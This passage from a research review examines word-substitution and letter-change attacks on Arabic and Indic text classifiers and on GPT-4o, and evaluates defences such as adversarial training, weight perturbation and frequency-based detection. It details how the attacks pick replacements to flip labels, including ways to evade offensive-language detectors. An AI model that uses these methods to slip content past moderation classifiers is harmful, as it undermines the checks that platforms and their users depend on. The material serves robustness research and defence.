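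The table covers seven of the twelve languages in the IndicSentiment dataset. The last column gives the accuracy after a different attack, which replaced letters with similar-sounding ones and so needed no synonyms.

| Language | Synonyms per word | Words per text | Accuracy before | After synonyms | After similar-sounding letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 10.8 | 30 | 96% | 16% | 29% |
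| Gujarati | 6.0 | 26 | 94% | 27% | 27% |
| Punjabi | 3.9 | 30 | 95% | 32% | 27% |
| Kannada | 3.2 | 20 | 94% | 62% | 32% |
| Bodo | 3.0 | 22 | 86% | 26% | 14% |
| Malayalam | 1.9 | 19 | 94% | 77% | 35% |
| Tamil | 1.1 | 21 | 95% | 79% | 33% |

The synonym attack had many more options in Hindi than in Malayalam, which may partly explain why the model seems far more robust in Malayalam. Multiplying the synonyms per word by the words per text gives about 325 possible single replacements for a Hindi text and 36 for a Malayalam one. When the attack changed letters instead, the gap between the two languages shrank from 61 points to 6.

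Across all twelve languages, the rank correlation between the number of synonyms and accuracy after the attack is −0.84, where −1 would mean that more synonyms always went with lower accuracy. Hindi also lost much more accuracy than Malayalam in the study's other two tasks, recognising paraphrases and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The number of synonyms can't fully explain why accuracy under attack differs between languages. Kannada and Bodo had about the same number of synonyms per word, but the model kept 62% accuracy in Kannada and only 26% in Bodo. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the model is vulnerable in Bodo because its training data contains little of the language. The letter attacks are also an imperfect comparison, because Malayalam words are about twice as long as Hindi words, so changing one letter alters less of the word. When the attack used letters that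 look alike, accuracy was 34% in Hindi and 60% in Malayalam, even though Malayalam had slightly more candidates per word.

Inflection may partly explain the shortage. Malayalam attaches many endings to its words, so a program that looked up words as they appeared in the text would have missed many entries. Ghosh and colleagues don't describe reducing the words to lemmas first.

The Hindi result could also exaggerate the model's weakness. A longer list of synonyms is likely to include more that don't fit the sentence, and people checked the letter changes but not the synonyms. A fairer comparison would give every language the same number of candidates per word and have speakers check the replacements.

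For Arabic, the shortage of candidate words matters most in attacks that use a wordnet. The attacks on AraBERT and MARBERT took candidates from a masked language model instead, but strict filters can reject most of them and cause the same shortage.

### Transfer to large language models

Mudryi and Ignatenko also tested whether GPT-4o, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2024, would misclassify their altered texts. They took 3,600 texts that one of the three smaller classifiers had misclassified, and prompted GPT-4o with a few labelled examples for each task. Each row of the table covers 600 texts.

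| Attack | Dataset | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered texts | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Reviews | 44.0% | 29.0% | 15.0 |
| TextFooler | Headlines | 61.8% | 61.0% | 0.8 |
| TextFooler | Telegram posts | 80.0% | 73.1% | 6.9 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Reviews | 28.8% | 21.0% | 7.8 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Headlines | 62.8% | 52.0% | 10.8 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Telegram posts | 72.0% | 64.2% | 7.8 |

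The abstract gives losses of 6.9 to 15.0 points but omits the 0.8-point loss on headlines, a net change of five texts. Every altered text had fooled a smaller classifier, so these losses suggest that most of the attacks did not transfer.

GPT-4o's loss on the reviews is the largest and also the hardest to interpret. It rated fewer than half of the original reviews correctly, although about 71% of the reviews in the full dataset have the top rating. It had not been trained on how these customers rate, and the line between a 4 and a 5 is partly subjective. In most of the review examples that Mudryi and Ignatenko print, the smaller classifier's answer changes by only one point. Some of GPT-4o's new answers may also be correct, because in most of the samples they checked, more than half of the replacements were faulty.

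Ouali and colleagues ran the closest Arabic test on Moroccan posts, again with replacements chosen to fool a smaller model. An attack that queried the large model directly could select synonyms that fooled that model, so it would probably succeed more often.

An attacker can also use a small model only to choose which words to change. Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, did this in Polish and found that changing letters and words drastically altered the predictions of several large language models. This method avoids the many queries needed for ranking, but the study changed letters as well as words, so it doesn't test synonyms alone.

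Other recent work on Arabic and large language models examines different kinds of robustness:

- *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* shuffles the answers to multiple-choice questions.
- Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, used misleading prompts and found the models more vulnerable in Arabic than in English.
- *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) studies dialect variation in German, Italian and Arabic.
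- *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a new Arabic-centred model, describes training questions with misspellings, mixed dialects and words run together, but lists no category for synonyms.

Alajmi and colleagues propose studying GPT models in future work. Apart from the Moroccan test, the Arabic evidence on word substitution comes from classifiers no larger than BERT.

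## Training Arabic models to withstand substitutions

In adversarial training, a developer attacks a classifier as an outsider would, then trains it on the texts that fooled it. In the hotel review example, a classifier downgraded the review when "excellent" replaced "exceptional". The developer would add the altered review to the training data with the label Excellent, so that the model learns to give both versions the same label.

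### Fixed and fresh attacked texts

The simplest version has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on ordinary texts.
2. Attack it and keep the altered texts that change its answer.
3. Add those texts to the training data with their original labels.
4. Train the classifier again.

The attacked texts stay the same while the model changes, so the retrained model may resist those particular replacements and still fail on others. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, avoided this with an image classifier by making new attacked examples at every training step. Their program took a batch of 32 pictures, altered 16 of them to fool the network as it then stood, and updated the weights once. The next batch therefore attacked a slightly different network. The loss for a batch of m pictures, k of them altered, was

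Loss = [Σ L(x, y) + λ Σ L(x′, y)] / [(m − k) + λk]

where the first sum covers the ordinary pictures and the second the altered ones. They set λ to 0.3, so an altered picture counted about a third as much as an ordinary one.

The training raised accuracy on pictures altered in a single step from about 30% to 74%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than one point. But an attack that took many small steps could still cut accuracy to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network. A defence that works against the attack used in training can therefore still fail against a stronger one.

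Generating new attacks on text takes a lot of computation. TextFooler needed 166 queries per review on short English film reviews, and at that rate, attacking 10,000 reviews once would take about 1.7 million queries. Alajmi and colleagues cite a procedure by Yoo and Qi (2021) that needs less computation. It uses gradients to build the attacks and a small model to check similarity.

Adversarial training also assumes that the original label is still correct after a substitution. The altered post that asks God to "protect" Nadine no longer implies a death, so adding it to the training data as Negative would train the classifier on a wrong label.

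### A small gain on hotel reviews and dialect posts

Alshahrani and colleagues added the texts that had fooled AraBERT to the original datasets, fine-tuned the model again, and then ran a new masked-model attack on the retrained model.

| Dataset | Score before attack | Score after attack | Score after attack, retrained model | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARD (hotel reviews) | 88.59% | 73.90% | 76.51% | 18% |
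| MSDA (dialect posts) | 90.55% | 63.62% | 65.69% | 8% |

They describe this as regaining at least 2% in accuracy, but the scores measure confidence, so the retrained model may not have been right more often. They don't report the attack's success rate after retraining. They also don't report a score on ordinary texts, so it is unknown whether the defence made the model worse on them. Fine-tuning a model twice on the same data can also give slightly different results. Retraining AraBERT without the attacked texts and attacking it again would show how much of the gain came from the defence.

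The gain may be small because the model was trained on few attacked texts. If they all came from the attack on 1,000 texts per dataset, they included about 510 hotel reviews and 260 dialect posts, or roughly 0.6% of each training set. It is unclear whether the second attack used the same 1,000 texts. If it did, the model had already been trained on altered versions of about half of those hotel reviews.

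### Larger gains on tweets

Alajmi and colleagues retrained all five of their models. The table gives accuracy after the two word-substitution attacks.

| Model | Masked-model attack, undefended | Masked-model attack, retrained | Conjunction attack, undefended | Conjunction attack, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 81% | 87.2% | 36% | 49.3% |
| CAMeLBERT-Mix | 70.7% | 86.5% | 73.5% | 81.3% |
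| MARBERT | 60% | 83.9% | 97.5% | 98.9% |
| mBERT | 47.8% | 71.1% | 83% | 85.8% |
| XLM-T | 50% | 78.3% | 55% | 76.4% |

Against the masked-model attack, AraBERT gained 6 points, MARBERT 24 and XLM-T 28. AraBERT had lost the least, but it also recovered a smaller share of its loss, 47% compared with 59% to 65% for the others. AraBERT still did no better than guessing after the conjunction attack. Alajmi and colleagues conclude that AraBERT made the greatest relative gains. That fits the results for the vowel-mark and look-alike-letter attacks, which had left AraBERT at or near zero, but not those for the masked-model attack.

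The training took 25–40% longer and lowered accuracy on ordinary tweets by roughly 1 to 2 points. These are small drawbacks if the gains are real, but Alajmi and colleagues do not say whether they ran a new attack on the retrained models or reused the old altered tweets. They report new accuracies but no new perturbation rates or similarity scores, which a new attack would have produced. They also do not say how many altered tweets were in the training data or how they kept them separate from those used for testing.

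If they reused the old tweets, the results show only that the models can handle replacements chosen to fool their earlier versions. That could partly explain why these gains are so much larger than the 2 to 3 points on hotel reviews and dialect posts, although the two studies also measure different things.

The paper compares the retrained MARBERT's 98.9% accuracy after the conjunction attack with the undefended model's 99% on ordinary tweets. If retraining lowered MARBERT's accuracy on ordinary tweets by 1 to 2 points, the retrained model scored 97% to 98% on them, so, oddly, it did slightly better on the attacked ones. A difference this small could be chance, but the same pattern is much stronger in the study that used AraVec.

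### Shifting the weights as well as the words

Radman and Duwairi defended their small networks against the attack that replaces words with AraVec neighbours. Because that attack needs only one gradient calculation, they could generate new attacked reviews throughout training.

In two of their three training schemes, they also used adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu, Xia and Wang proposed in 2020. It temporarily changes the model's weights in the direction that increases its errors. For each batch of reviews, the program does the following:

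1. Attack the reviews, using the model's current weights.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss on the attacked reviews with respect to the weights.
3. Scale the gradient to the length of each layer's weights and add it to them, which raises the loss.
4. Calculate a training update with the shifted weights and apply it.
5. Undo the shift but keep the update.

If w stands for the weights, v for the shift and η for the size of the training step, the result of a simple update is

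w_new = w − η ∇L(w + v)

Training aims to produce a model whose answers stay correct when its inputs or weights change slightly. The change to the weights depends on the whole batch, whereas the change to each review depends only on that review.

The table gives the LSTM's weighted F1 on the test reviews. Weighted F1 is the average of the two labels' F1 scores, weighted by the number of reviews with each label.

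| Training | Original reviews | Attacked reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.824 | 0.576 |
| Attacked reviews only | 0.706 | 0.836 |
| Attacked reviews only, with shifted weights | 0.732 | 0.886 |
| Original and attacked reviews, with shifted weights | 0.816 | 0.847 |

Shifting the weights improved both scores when the model trained only on attacked reviews. Adding the original reviews then restored most of the lost performance on ordinary text. Part of that recovery may come from a change in how Radman and Duwairi chose which version of the model to keep. In making that choice, they gave attacked reviews twice the weight of original ones when the model trained only on attacked reviews, and reversed the ratio when it trained on both.

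They did not train on original and attacked reviews together without the weight shift. That setup would be closest to ordinary adversarial training, so it is unclear how much the weight shift adds.

### Why a higher score on attacked texts is a warning sign

All three defended versions of the LSTM scored higher on attacked reviews than on the originals. An attack should make a review harder to classify, so a good defence would bring the two scores close together. If the attacked reviews become easier than the originals, the model has probably learned to use traces of the attack.

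Kurakin and colleagues found this effect in images and called it "label leaking". Their attack altered each picture based on its correct label, so the alteration contained information about the label. The network learned to use this information, and its accuracy on attacked pictures rose above its accuracy on ordinary ones. The effect disappeared when they used an attack that did not need the correct label, or one that took many steps.

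Radman and Duwairi's attack uses the correct label and takes a single step. If it often changes *mumtāz* "excellent" to *sayyiʾ* "bad" in positive reviews, a model trained only on attacked reviews could learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. The model would then classify attacked reviews correctly but misclassify real complaints, which would fit the LSTM's scores of 0.836 and 0.706.

Removing the correct label from the attack might not prevent label leaking, since *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports it in images even without the label. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes another way a defence can appear more effective than it is. A network trained on one-step attacks learned to make its gradients less informative, so following them was worse than moving in a random direction. The one-step attack failed, but the network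 was still easy to fool by other means.

Radman and Duwairi noticed the pattern and offer three hypotheses. Two concern the approximations in their attack, which alters the inputs but not the weights and is then limited to real words. The third is that the model has overfitted to the attacked training reviews, which the attacked test reviews may resemble.

The approximations could explain why the attack does little damage, but a weak attack alone should leave the score on attacked reviews at or just below the score on ordinary reviews. Overfitting explains how it could be higher. Radman and Duwairi left this for future work because the attacked reviews change throughout training and are hard to track.

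Their defended models faced new attacks on reviews that were not in the training data. But training and testing used the same attack method, so a model could still benefit from recognising its patterns. A stronger test would try each of the ten neighbours in turn, without using gradients, or take synonyms from a wordnet. If the LSTM still scored about 0.85, the defence would be much more convincing.

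### Defences tested only on other attacks

Two other Arabic studies used adversarial training but did not test their defended models on word substitutions. Alshahrani and Aksoy tested theirs on altered letters and on posts translated into English and back.

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Building Robust Offensive Language Detection*, Ouali and colleagues included synonym attacks in the training data for GPT-4o mini and ArabianGPT, but then tested the models only on changes to letters and spacing and on added sentences. They still list a 39.61% improvement against word-level attacks. That figure matches the average of two attack success rates from other papers, 68% and 31%, minus the 9.89% success rate for inserting spaces into posts given to the retrained GPT-4o mini. It therefore doesn't measure resistance to synonyms. They could have measured this by attacking the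 test posts with synonyms again and giving them to the retrained models.

### Detecting substitutions by word frequency

A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect altered texts. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, found that attacks on English tend to replace common words with rarer ones. When the WordNet-based attack PWWS altered long film reviews, a typical replaced word occurred about 1,000 times in the training data and its substitute about 80 times.

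Their detector replaces every rare word with its most common synonym or neighbouring word, then runs the classifier again. If y is the label of the submitted text X, and X′ is the version with common words, the detector flags X when

F_y(X) − F_y(X′) > γ

The threshold γ limits false alarms to about 10% of ordinary texts. In one example, PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the classifier switched its label from positive to negative. The detector restored both original words, and the classifier's confidence in the negative label fell from 56.3% to almost zero.

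The detector's best F1 was 91.4%, against a simple attack on long film reviews. Against PWWS on the same reviews, it caught 76.4% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 9.3% of ordinary reviews. At those rates, the detector seems less useful where attacks are rare. If 100 out of 10,000 posts were attacked, it would catch about 76 of them and wrongly flag about 920 ordinary posts.

Alajmi and colleagues describe this detector in their literature review, but they tested adversarial training as their defence. None of the three Arabic experiments on defending against word substitution tried frequency-based detection.

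An Arabic version of the detector would need changes. Clitics and endings divide one word's occurrences among many written forms, so *wa-l-mawqiʿ* "and the location" could look rare even though *mawqiʿ* is common. Counting lemmas would help with MSA, but dialect spelling varies, so ordinary dialect words would still look suspicious. The detector also needs a good list of synonyms or neighbours, because a wrong replacement could change the meaning of an unaltered text.

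Masked-model attacks on Arabic may be harder to detect by looking for rare words, because these models often suggest common ones. Mozes and colleagues did not test such attacks. When they limited their own attacks to substitutes as common as the original words, the attacks became much weaker, but partly because fewer candidates remained. A masked language model can offer candidates for any word, so an attacker using one might be able to avoid rare words without weakening the attack as much.
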